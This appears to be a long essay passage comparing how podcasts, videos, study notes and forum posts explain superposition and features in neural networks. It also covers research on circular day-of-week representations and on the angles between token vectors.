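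The researchers' explanations have gaps too. Bricken and Olah don't say how a network removes false signals, and only Nanda connects ReLU with superposition.

None of the explainers covers importance properly. Olah comes closest when he questions Italy's rank among English concepts, but he uses the example only to argue that a model runs out of dimensions. In the toy model, importance also affects which features get a dimension to themselves. Without this point, listeners miss one reason a network might have a clean curve detector alongside a neuron that responds to both animal faces and cars.

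A podcast has an advantage over a video because somebody can ask what a feature is. Patel asked directly, and Fridman offered a definition for Olah to accept. Sanderson uses "feature" throughout his lesson without defining it.

Nanda is the best of the explainers at keeping a property separate from the direction that represents it, a distinction the others tend to lose. He first lists properties that a network might detect in "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", for example that the sentence is in English or that the next word should be a city. He then asks how the network stores them and offers directions as the most plausible answer.

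### Shared simplifications

Nearly every feature in these explanations is something with a name, such as Michael Jordan, Italy, the Eiffel Tower or birds. Speakers can hardly use an example that has no name, but a long list of named things suggests to listeners that a model's features match encyclopedia entries.

Olah gives two examples that don't fit this picture. Some written characters have no token of their own, so his team's one-layer model had to produce them in two halves. One feature was active after the first half and another after the second, which let the model predict what kind of token should come next. He also says that a feature for "the" in mathematical text could just as well be described as a feature for predicting words like "vector" and "matrix", depending on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it does.

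The explainers also describe each concept as a single direction. Bricken and Olah both mention that some features might instead form a continuous surface, but neither builds this into the explanation.

Another shared assumption is that the features exist before anyone looks for them. Sanderson describes a sparse autoencoder as a tool for extracting "what the true features are". Olah compares it to a telescope that reveals more and smaller stars as it improves. But Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders also replace simple features with combinations, and a better telescope does nothing similar to stars. Bricken is the exception, since he brings up feature splitting himself.

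Finally, the explainers make the available space sound almost unlimited. Nanda says that exponentially many directions can have a dot product of 0.1 with each other (about 84 degrees apart). Sanderson says a model can store "many, many more ideas" than it has dimensions. Olah thinks real networks might store even more features than the theory suggests. The theory allows any set of features to be active together, but some real features rarely occur together, and a network can overlap those more heavily.

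However, Olah also names sparsity and the number of parameters as limits, while Sanderson gives no limit except the angle.

### The case for a simpler story

Sanderson spends about four minutes on superposition in a 23-minute lesson that is mainly about the MLP block. That leaves no room for the toy model's loss function or the difference between alternating and simultaneous interference. He calls superposition a hypothesis and links to Anthropic's posts for more detail.

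Explainers can easily defend leaving out feature importance because it takes a while to explain, and a viewer who has never heard of it won't reach wrong conclusions about how much a model can store.

Sanderson could, by contrast, have explained sparsity in one sentence, like Olah's remark about Japan and Italy. His viewers would then have known why a model can still work with so many overlapping directions, and they would have had a reason to expect a limit.

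### Study notes on the 3Blue1Brown lesson

Two sets of English study notes differ in how they treat this gap. One fills it by explaining that interference does little harm when features are rarely active but becomes a problem when they are often active. This point isn't in the lesson and may have come from the toy-models paper, which the notes list as a reference.

But the same writer defines sparse activation as most neurons being inactive and calls this crucial to superposition. Superposition needs features to be rarely active, but if each feature is spread over many neurons, even a few active features can switch on a large share of them. The writer also says GPT-3 has room for billions to trillions of directions 85 to 88 degrees apart. That is right at 85 degrees, but at 88 the usual counting arguments don't guarantee even as many directions as GPT-3 has dimensions.

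The other writer, who had seen the correction on the lesson's web page, used the range of 85 to 95 degrees and copied Yoder's figures. These notes don't mention sparsity or interference. The writer also called superposition a major reason models improve so much with size, which Sanderson offered only as a possibility.

*Superposition*, a page of notes in Japanese, repeats the video's original range of 89 to 91 degrees. It opens with a good question: if each of a word vector's 300 dimensions stood for one quality, such as how fruit-like or godlike something is, could the vector describe only 300 qualities? The page then follows Sanderson's answer closely and, like his, doesn't cover how many qualities can be present at once.

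### 662,000 ideas in 768 numbers

The clearest misreading is in *I want to give you headache*, a blog post about GPT-2 Small. The blogger, an interpretability researcher, calculates that a vector of 768 numbers can store 662,000 ideas, then asks why, if so, anyone needed to build models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The blogger doesn't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. The post gives the number of vectors as roughly exp(ε × dimensions). The cosine of 89 degrees is 0.01745, and

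exp(0.01745 × 768) ≈ 662,000

The blogger's figure seems to combine the angle in Sanderson's video with a formula that has ε in the exponent where it should have ε². With the 89-degree limit, the Welch bound allows at most 1,002 directions in 768 dimensions, so the figure is more than 600 times too high.

Sanderson didn't give this formula, but anyone who believed his faulty demonstration would have had no reason to find 662,000 surprising.

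The blogger's question about size is sensible and reflects another omission. Sanderson doesn't distinguish between how many directions fit and how many weights a model needs to use them. Even if 662,000 directions did fit, reading each one with its own dot product would take 508 million weights, about four times GPT-2 Small's total.

The blogger correctly explains one difficult point, that neurons can respond to several things even without superposition. Sanderson doesn't say this, so the blogger must have read other material too.

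### Can anyone know what a model is thinking?

A forum reader who recommended the lesson had assumed that GPT-3 could assess a token in only about 50,000 ways, one for each neuron in a block. After learning about superposition, the reader concluded that nobody can truly know what a model is thinking, because there are too many superpositions to take into account.

The reader's pessimism again reflects the missing sparsity. The number of features a model could use may be enormous, but sparse autoencoders usually describe a single activation vector with a few dozen. Sanderson mentions these autoencoders at the end of the lesson, so he is less pessimistic than the reader.

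Olah also worries about exponential growth, but he sees features as the solution. The volume of activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could examine every region of it. If each vector breaks down into features with one meaning each, researchers can study the features separately instead of considering every combination. In his view, superposition makes the features harder to find, but a model whose activations had no such parts would be much worse for researchers.

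### Learners who used other sources

One reader, in notes on the toy-models paper, recommends Nanda's walkthrough to anyone with more time. The notes include sparsity, interference and importance, and illustrate importance by saying that a language model gains more from knowing which language a text is in than from representing the word "rearview". Their main omission is what ReLU does. They are better than most notes on the 3Blue1Brown lesson, but the reader was working from the paper, so Nanda's video may have contributed little.

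Strad, a recent graduate who set out to write a short article every day, explained superposition on the Effective Altruism Forum without naming a video or podcast as a source. The article keeps the idea that concepts rarely occur together, with pizza and the Roman Empire as its example. But Strad writes that a model can use "any arbitrary direction" for a concept, which leaves out interference. Two directions one degree apart would interfere so much that they would be of little use for two unrelated concepts.

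A listener's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website compares superposition to the way linguists describe speech sounds. A language has a few dozen sounds, and linguists tell them apart with a smaller number of features. For example, "b" and "p" are both made with the lips, but only "b" uses the voice.

This clever comparison describes ordinary combinations of features, not superposition. Three yes-or-no features can distinguish eight sounds and need only three perpendicular directions. Because there are no more features than dimensions, the features don't have to interfere with each other. It is easy to confuse the two from Bricken's account, because he describes neurons that respond to several things without saying that the features' directions overlap.

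The same listener also connects superposition with older theories in which each brain cell takes part in many patterns. This comparison is more accurate. *Toy Models of Superposition* has many predecessors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes superposition as one kind of distributed representation, in which a network spreads information over many units.

### The Hacker News debate

The thread lawrenceyan started about Yoder's article received 286 points and 94 comments in its first half-day. The commenters reacted more to the article than to the lesson, but their arguments show which parts of the idea are hard to understand.

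One commenter estimated that 12,000 dimensions could hold 12,000! concepts (12,000 × 11,999 × 11,998 and so on). After another reader objected, the commenter changed this to 2^12,000, the number of ways to choose a set of dimensions. Both figures leave out interference, since two sets that share nearly all their dimensions would be hard for a network to tell apart. They also count every possible combination of dimensions as a concept, but a combination is a feature only if the model uses it for something.

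Another commenter asked why the puzzle needs any advanced mathematics, since a model with directions for "evil" and "scientist" doesn't need a separate one for "evil scientist". Olah's pizza example raises the same difficulty, and Sanderson doesn't address it, so the objection isn't a misreading.

Other commenters raised points that the geometry lesson omits. One pointed out that a network's nonlinear steps can pick out vectors that are far from perpendicular. Another argued that the article was much too optimistic about capacity, because the harder task is to preserve the relationships between similar concepts. But nobody in the thread mentioned that the number of usable directions depends on how many concepts are active at once.

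One commenter complained that Anthropic's posts discuss features at length without defining them concretely, and that newcomers who learn from those posts pick up the same sloppy style. The toy-models paper discusses definitions but doesn't settle on one. If the commenter is right, some of the vagueness in videos and podcasts comes from the papers they explain.

Someone else had repeatedly come across the claim that language models are quantum "because superposition". This confusion comes from the name, so a better explanation of the mechanism might not prevent it.

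### Tracing influence

Most of these people had several sources, so finding the same mistake in a video and in someone's notes doesn't prove that one led to the other. Copied wording is better evidence. Sanderson talks about how many vectors one can "cram into a space", and the phrase appears almost unchanged in the post about 662,000 ideas and in a newsletter article on how language models work, which also repeats the claim about exponential growth. The Japanese notes translate the phrase.

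The most direct evidence is in *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024). Jeff Edmonds of York University writes that he got excited when he learned from the channel that networks can store more features than they have dimensions. He then read the toy-models paper and set out to prove results about superposition, using random directions instead of trained ones.

Edmonds immediately restores the sparsity assumption that the lesson left out. He assumes that at most k of the n features are active and shows that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k log n if the network may make some mistakes. Garg and colleagues' k² requirement is stricter because it allows no combination to fail. So the omission did no lasting harm to a mathematically trained viewer who went on to read the paper.

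He also compares representing two features as an opposed pair with representing one and ignoring the other. If features are either on or off, the pair has the lower expected error when each feature is present in no more than half of inputs.

An algebra mistake makes a later step in Edmonds's analysis seem to contradict the toy model. He concludes that opposed pairs are worthwhile only if m ≥ 2n²/k. With n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and k = 2 active features, this would require 5 ≥ 400, and he writes that something must be wrong. He reversed the inequality when he rearranged it. The correct condition is m ≤ 2n²/k, which these numbers satisfy, so his analysis agrees with the experiment.

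### More features than parameters

Bricken's slip about features outnumbering parameters shows why a shared mistake is weak evidence of influence, since similar claims appear in several research papers.

*Summing Up the Facts*, which Nanda co-wrote, refers to toy set-ups with "more features than parameter count". It came out in February 2024, a month before the podcast, so the mistake didn't start with Bricken. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes superposition to data features greatly outnumbering a model's parameters. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that networks can store exponentially more information than their parameter count suggests, although Morris and colleagues measured only a few bits per parameter.

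All three cite the toy-models paper, which makes no such claim, rather than the podcast. *Scaling Monosemanticity* states more carefully that a layer of dimension n "may linearly represent many more than n features". The error most likely arises because people mix up dimensions, neurons and parameters, which all describe a network's size.

Explainers who read the papers can still make other mistakes. In a 2024 Conf42 talk, a speaker named Bolu explained superposition from Anthropic's research and said that the team had extracted "way over 100,000 reasonable features" from 512 neurons. Such a count depends on the size of the autoencoder, so it doesn't measure how many features the network had.

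### Courses and reading lists

Courses for newcomers seem to rely more on papers and exercises than on these videos. An earlier course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, assigned the toy-models paper. BlueDot's current introduction, *Unit 4*, includes a different video about what neural networks learn and an interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, in which he explains why he thinks sparse autoencoders are overrated. Its students therefore hear a less hopeful account than the audience of his 2024 lecture did.

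Nanda's teaching has the clearest place in a curriculum. According to *ARENA 2.0*, a report on a training program for AI safety engineers, participants spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, and much of the material was based on Nanda's open-source work. They also did many exercises, which give learners a chance to discover misunderstandings. The University of Chicago's *Course roadmap* lists factual recall and superposition as separate topics, which Sanderson combines in one lesson.

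The 3Blue1Brown videos appear more often in informal lists. *Mech Interp reading list* has the channel's neural network series near the top, as an introduction to language models. *AI interpretability pack* lists the channel under videos and the toy-models paper under crucial papers. The course catalogue Class Central lists the lesson, but that doesn't show that anyone learned from it.

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz also list the series, along with the toy-models paper, among the references for their talk *Mechanistic Interpretability and How LLMs Understand*. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they write that models can superpose features that rarely occur together. Sanderson doesn't make that point, so they didn't rely on his lesson alone.

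### The missing evidence

View counts wouldn't show how much these explanations shaped people's beliefs. Superposition comes up late in both the 3Blue1Brown video and the Lex Fridman episode, so many people counted as viewers may never have reached it. Learners who publish notes are also unusual, because they cared enough to write and often looked up the paper. People who watched once and moved on wouldn't have published notes, and they are probably more likely to have kept a simplified picture.

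Nobody appears to have surveyed newcomers about where they first heard of superposition and what they think a feature is, or tested viewers before and after one of these explanations. Researchers could run a cheap experiment by showing one group Sanderson's four-minute explanation as it is and another group the same explanation with a sentence about sparsity added, then asking both groups what happens when a thousand features are active at once.

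## Whether a feature is a single fixed direction

The belief that newcomers are most likely to take from these explanations is that a feature is a direction. Sanderson builds his example on it, and Olah agreed to it in two words on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested the belief on real language models and found features that need at least two dimensions. (Joshua Engels also led the study of what Gemma Scope's autoencoders miss.)

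### What counts as a multidimensional feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for each input on which the feature is active. The length of the list is the feature's number of dimensions. Since anyone could glue two ordinary features together and call the result two-dimensional, they add a test. A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split its values into two parts,

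Rf + c = (a, b)

that are either independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places in a text might be independent, so they would count as two features. Breeds of dog might each have a separate direction, with only one active at a time, so they would count as several. If no rotation and shift can split a feature in either way, it is irreducible.

Real data never meets these conditions exactly, so the team uses two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the two parts share across all rotations, which is zero if the parts are independent. The second is the largest share of the feature's values that fit inside a narrow straight strip, which is high if part of the feature is often switched off.

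For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. If seven equally common days sat at the corners of a perfect heptagon, a line could pass through at most two of them, or 29% of the points. The 47.5% score is higher, so the real points are messier than a perfect heptagon, but they still looked less reducible than those in a typical group of features.

### Why one direction is not enough

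Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees. Two perpendicular directions give these readings:

| Day | Angle | Reading along Monday's direction | Reading along the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
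| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Monday's direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Turning the direction slightly would give all seven days different readings. But the reading rises and falls once around the circle, so if the model also represents times between the days, some other moment in the week will always have the same reading as Tuesday.

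Using only one direction also makes it harder to calculate with days. Moving two days forward is a rotation of 103 degrees, so the new reading along Monday's direction is −0.22 times the old one minus 0.97 times the perpendicular reading. For Tuesday this gives −0.90, which is Thursday's reading. For Sunday it gives 0.62, which is Tuesday's reading. Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along Monday's direction but lead to different answers, so the model has to use the perpendicular reading as well.

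If each day were a single number, no linear step could move every day to the next, because scaling and shifting can't take seven different values around a loop and back to where they started. A network could still look up each answer with nonlinear steps or give each day its own dimension, but placing the days on a circle takes only two dimensions and one matrix.

### Finding the circles

An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so Engels and colleagues used this feature splitting as a clue. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

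In GPT-2, the researchers found circular representations of the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

They do not know why they found so few clear examples. Many of the other high-scoring groups may be features nobody has managed to interpret, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or multidimensional features may be rare. The results disprove the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but give little indication of how common the exceptions are.

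### Changing the day inside the model

A circle in the activations might have no effect on what the model does. To check, the team gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it also has the circles.

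The team then tried to change the day or month that Mistral and Llama were calculating from. They trained a linear map from the activation vector at each day's name to that day's point on a circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the vector to Friday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, it should answer "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday".

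They ran this test 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months. In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt that said "Friday". The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

The circle the autoencoder had found in Mistral also worked. At layer 8, it made the new answer about 7 times as likely as the old one on average (a logit difference of −2.01), compared with 13 times (−2.58) for a circle fitted directly to these prompts. When the team applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still made the new answer about 10 times as likely as the old one, while the fitted circle had no effect. The autoencoder may have found something closer to what the model uses throughout these layers.

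Finally, the team moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle. The results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. This is strong evidence that the model uses a two-dimensional feature, and better evidence than the shape of a plot.

### Is a circle still linear?

Olah replied in a note that Anthropic published in July 2024, after an earlier version of the paper came out. He wrote that the toy-models paper had combined two claims under the name "linear representation": that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim much more important.

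He names two requirements for linear behavior. The model must represent several features at once by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature by a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can meet both requirements, because the angle gives the day, the length gives its strength, and the model can add the resulting vector to those for other features. Engels and colleagues found that the days in GPT-2 form something like a cone, with a larger circle when the feature is stronger, which roughly fits the second requirement.

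Olah compares such a manifold to a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Each point on it has its own direction, so a model can still detect a particular day with one neuron. Along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday has a value of 1, Monday and Wednesday have 0.62, and the other days have less. A bias of −0.63 followed by ReLU leaves 0.37 for Tuesday and zero for every other day. Because Tuesday has its own direction, one can also still steer a model toward it by adding that direction.

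Accepting the reply means giving up the idea that learners are most likely to remember, that each feature has one direction. It also makes features harder to count. The days of the week could be one feature, seven features, or infinitely many if every moment of the week counts as a feature. Seven features in two dimensions would look like superposition, but the overlap between Tuesday and Wednesday isn't interference in the usual sense, because it reflects a real similarity between them.

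The weaker hypothesis would still be false if a longer vector in the same direction meant something different, as with a neuron whose small values mean "cat" and larger ones "dog". Olah says such a discovery would send researchers "back to the drawing board", whereas most of their work could accommodate multidimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Csordás and others that reports non-linear representations in recurrent networks, an older type of language model.

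There is little left to disagree about in the case of the circles. Engels and colleagues call them linear because they lie in a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They also revised the superposition hypothesis to match. In their version, an activation vector is

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, not a single strength, and each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. Any direction from one subspace must be nearly perpendicular to any direction from another, but directions within a subspace can be as close as the feature requires.

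### Continuous features

Distinguishing a single continuous feature from several simple ones that occur together is harder. Anthropic's note suggests checking for values in between. If the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favors a continuous feature.

Engels and colleagues report a test like this in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "Monday" was, and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday. This supports a continuous circle, but a model with a separate feature for each day could produce a similar result by mixing two of them. An equal mix of neighboring days would be only 10% closer to the center than a point on the circle, which would be hard to see on a plot.

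Olah also points out that a model may need to tell apart nearby points on a continuous shape, even though their directions are nearly parallel. It could do so by bending the shape into extra dimensions. A researcher who sees a clean circle in two dimensions and dismisses the other dimensions as noise might then discard part of the feature.

Later researchers have applied these ideas beyond calendar concepts. Engels and colleagues cite *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark on ordinary arithmetic. The 2026 paper on subspace-aware autoencoders treated multidimensional features as a general problem for tools that assign one direction at a time.

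### Do real vectors look nearly perpendicular?

Popular explanations also suggest that the directions in a real model are nearly perpendicular. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so researchers have instead measured the angles between its token vectors, which the model starts from before it processes any context. Luisto compared every pair of token vectors in 13 models and found large differences.

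| Model | Dimensions | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Angle for the mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 89° |
| T5 small | 512 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 87° |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 74° |
| BERT base, uncased | 768 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 64° |
| DistilBERT, uncased | 768 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 58° |
| Random directions, for comparison | 768 | 0 | 0.04 | 90° |

By the 85-degree standard, a typical pair of token vectors is nearly perpendicular in RoBERTa base but not in GPT-2. However, GPT-2's cosines cluster tightly around 0.27, which suggests that its token vectors share a component. If that component were the same for every token, it would be about half as long as each vector. Subtracting it would leave vectors that are nearly perpendicular on average, with cosines spread about twice as widely as those of random vectors.

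A shared component doesn't necessarily cause interference. If it is always present, the next layer can cancel its effect with a bias. The model can therefore read features accurately even when their average cosine is large.

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured token vectors in dozens of open models. He estimated how much overlap between unrelated directions each model tolerates by taking the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups, with values above 0.2 or below 0.1. Luisto's figures would put GPT-2 in the high group, at about 0.38. Gemma 7B is an extreme case, with a value close to 1.

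Nearly all the models in the high group use the same matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because some models in the low group do the same and some in the high group don't. Within the low group, wider models tended to have smaller overlaps, although few had more than 6,000 dimensions.

Llama 2 7B is in the low group, with a value of 0.0645, or an angle of 86 degrees. By Guha's own measure, random directions in the same space would have a value of about 0.03, so they would overlap less than Llama's tokens do. Guha nevertheless concludes that training packs directions together far better than chance, because he calculates that only about 277 random directions could keep every overlap below 0.0645, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But the tokens don't keep every overlap below 0.0645 either. That value is two standard deviations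 above the mean, a limit that normally leaves about 2% of pairs over it, which would be roughly 12 million here.

Guha's other observations fit this better. He points out that token vectors are nearly perpendicular before training and that training mostly preserves this. The main change is that the vectors for related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", move closer together.

### The same geometry in random vectors

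If random vectors are nearly perpendicular, finding perpendicular directions in a trained model is weak evidence that the model learned to arrange them that way. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, makes this objection to two 2024 papers on the geometry of concepts. One of the papers reported that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals, and that categories of animal form regular shapes similar to triangles and tetrahedra.

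The forum post repeats the analysis on categories that should not behave this way: made-up groups of unrelated words, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These also formed the regular shapes and had perpendicular directions. Words for joy were perpendicular to words for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. The same geometry appeared even when the model's output vectors, which it uses to predict tokens, were replaced with random ones.

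Part of the cause is whitening, which both papers apply before measuring angles. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the words meant. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but high-dimensional vectors are close to perpendicular anyway.

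A commenter added that the analysis includes mammals when it calculates the direction for animals. Mammals would therefore score highly on both directions even if the categories were meaningless. The model may still have a feature for mammals, but we can't determine that from these measurements.

Engels and colleagues have better evidence. Random vectors would not arrange the days of the week in calendar order, and moving a vector around the circle changed the model's answer as predicted.

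### Why token vectors are not features

A token vector usually combines several features, so the angle between two tokens can differ greatly from the angles between their features. In Olah's simplified example, "king" is royal plus male and "queen" is royal plus female. Even if all three features are perpendicular and equally strong, the two words are only 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5) because they share the royal feature.

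The reverse can happen too. Suppose features u and v are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −0.5. One token has only u, at strength 1. Another has u at strength 1 and v at strength 2. Their dot product is

u · (u + 2v) = 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0

so the tokens are perpendicular even though their features aren't, and even though they share one.

Token vectors also contain no context, so they can't include features the model computes later, such as the fact that "Jordan" in a particular sentence refers to Michael Jordan. Guha therefore presents the step from token vectors to features as a hypothesis and suggests measuring angles in later layers.

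He is less cautious about sparse autoencoders. He argues that because Anthropic extracted millions of features from a model with far fewer dimensions, the features must be nearly perpendicular. But this only means that they can't all be exactly perpendicular. Many could point in similar directions, as neighboring days on a circle do and as ravens and eagles may.

Measuring token vectors can disprove the claim that all the vectors in a model are nearly perpendicular, and it can reveal a shared component, but it can't establish superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition as overlapping feature directions together with a way to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Angles between token vectors don't measure the overlap between features or how accurately each feature can be recovered. A better test would start with directions known to affect the model's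 output, compare the angles between them with the angles between random directions, and check how accurately later layers can read them.

### Ameisen on Latent Space

Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic explained superposition to an audience of engineers in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He was the lead author of a paper on circuit tracing, which tracks how features in a model influence one another.

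He starts with everything a language model has to represent, including colors, cities, streets and the hours of the day. These concepts far outnumber the model's neurons or dimensions, so it has to pack them together. With two neurons and five concepts, he says, it might arrange the directions like the spokes of a wheel. This is the pentagon from the toy-models paper. He correctly describes its directions as not fully perpendicular, since neighboring spokes are 72 degrees apart.

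Ameisen keeps the idea that each concept has one direction. The hours of the day are an awkward example of this, because a model might arrange them in a circle, as Mistral does with the days of the week, and all twenty-four would then need only two dimensions.

He mentions sparsity only as something researchers train an autoencoder to have. He doesn't connect sparsity with the model's use of overlapping directions, and he leaves out ReLU, so an engineer would learn what the autoencoder does but not why the compression works.

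He is more careful when he talks about actual features. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned out to be closer to awe at the bridge's beauty. In one of his diagrams, a single block stands for five features that do the same thing, which his team had grouped by hand. He tells the Latent Space hosts that the dictionaries aren't perfect and may never be, in which case researchers might need a different kind of model to explain what they miss. Listeners hear that a feature found by an autoencoder may not match one concept, but he doesn't tell them that a concept may need more than one direction.

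### Nanda on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Neel Nanda said that a concept in a model often has its own direction. In his simplified picture, moving up might mean happy instead of sad, while moving sideways might turn a noun into a verb. He added that this "doesn't necessarily seem universally true" but called it a valuable heuristic.

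His main example is a paper, led by Andy Arditi, that found a single direction for refusing harmful requests. Even here, he says, researchers have really found the refusal direction "plus a bunch of jitter", which is good enough to predict whether a model will refuse but not for very precise work.

Like Chan, Nanda distinguishes features that are merely not aligned with the neurons from features that overlap. He says that when features overlap, a model that is refusing can also seem to be doing a little of something else. His explanation of this distinction uses no mathematics and is simpler than any of the six earlier ones.

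As in his 2024 lecture, Nanda presents sparsity mainly as a clue for finding concepts, but this time he also explains how feature absorption can make the clue misleading. An autoencoder may learn a direction for words that start with E except "elephant", which he says is a direction but not a concept. Listeners learn from this that not every direction a tool finds is a feature, a point the lecture did not cover.

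Nanda gives no example of a concept that needs several directions when he explains this, although he could have used one from earlier in the interview. There, he recalls finding that a small model used trigonometry to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). Engels and colleagues cite that work as an early case of a model representing numbers on a circle, but Nanda uses it to illustrate that researchers often can't guess what they will find inside a model.

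He still expects models to keep representing concepts linearly as they grow and their designs change, but he no longer expects researchers to get a complete list of those concepts, only "noisy partial approximations". He also doubts that every concept people care about is on the list. Deception, for example, might have its own direction, or it might emerge from many simple rules that individually have nothing to do with deception.
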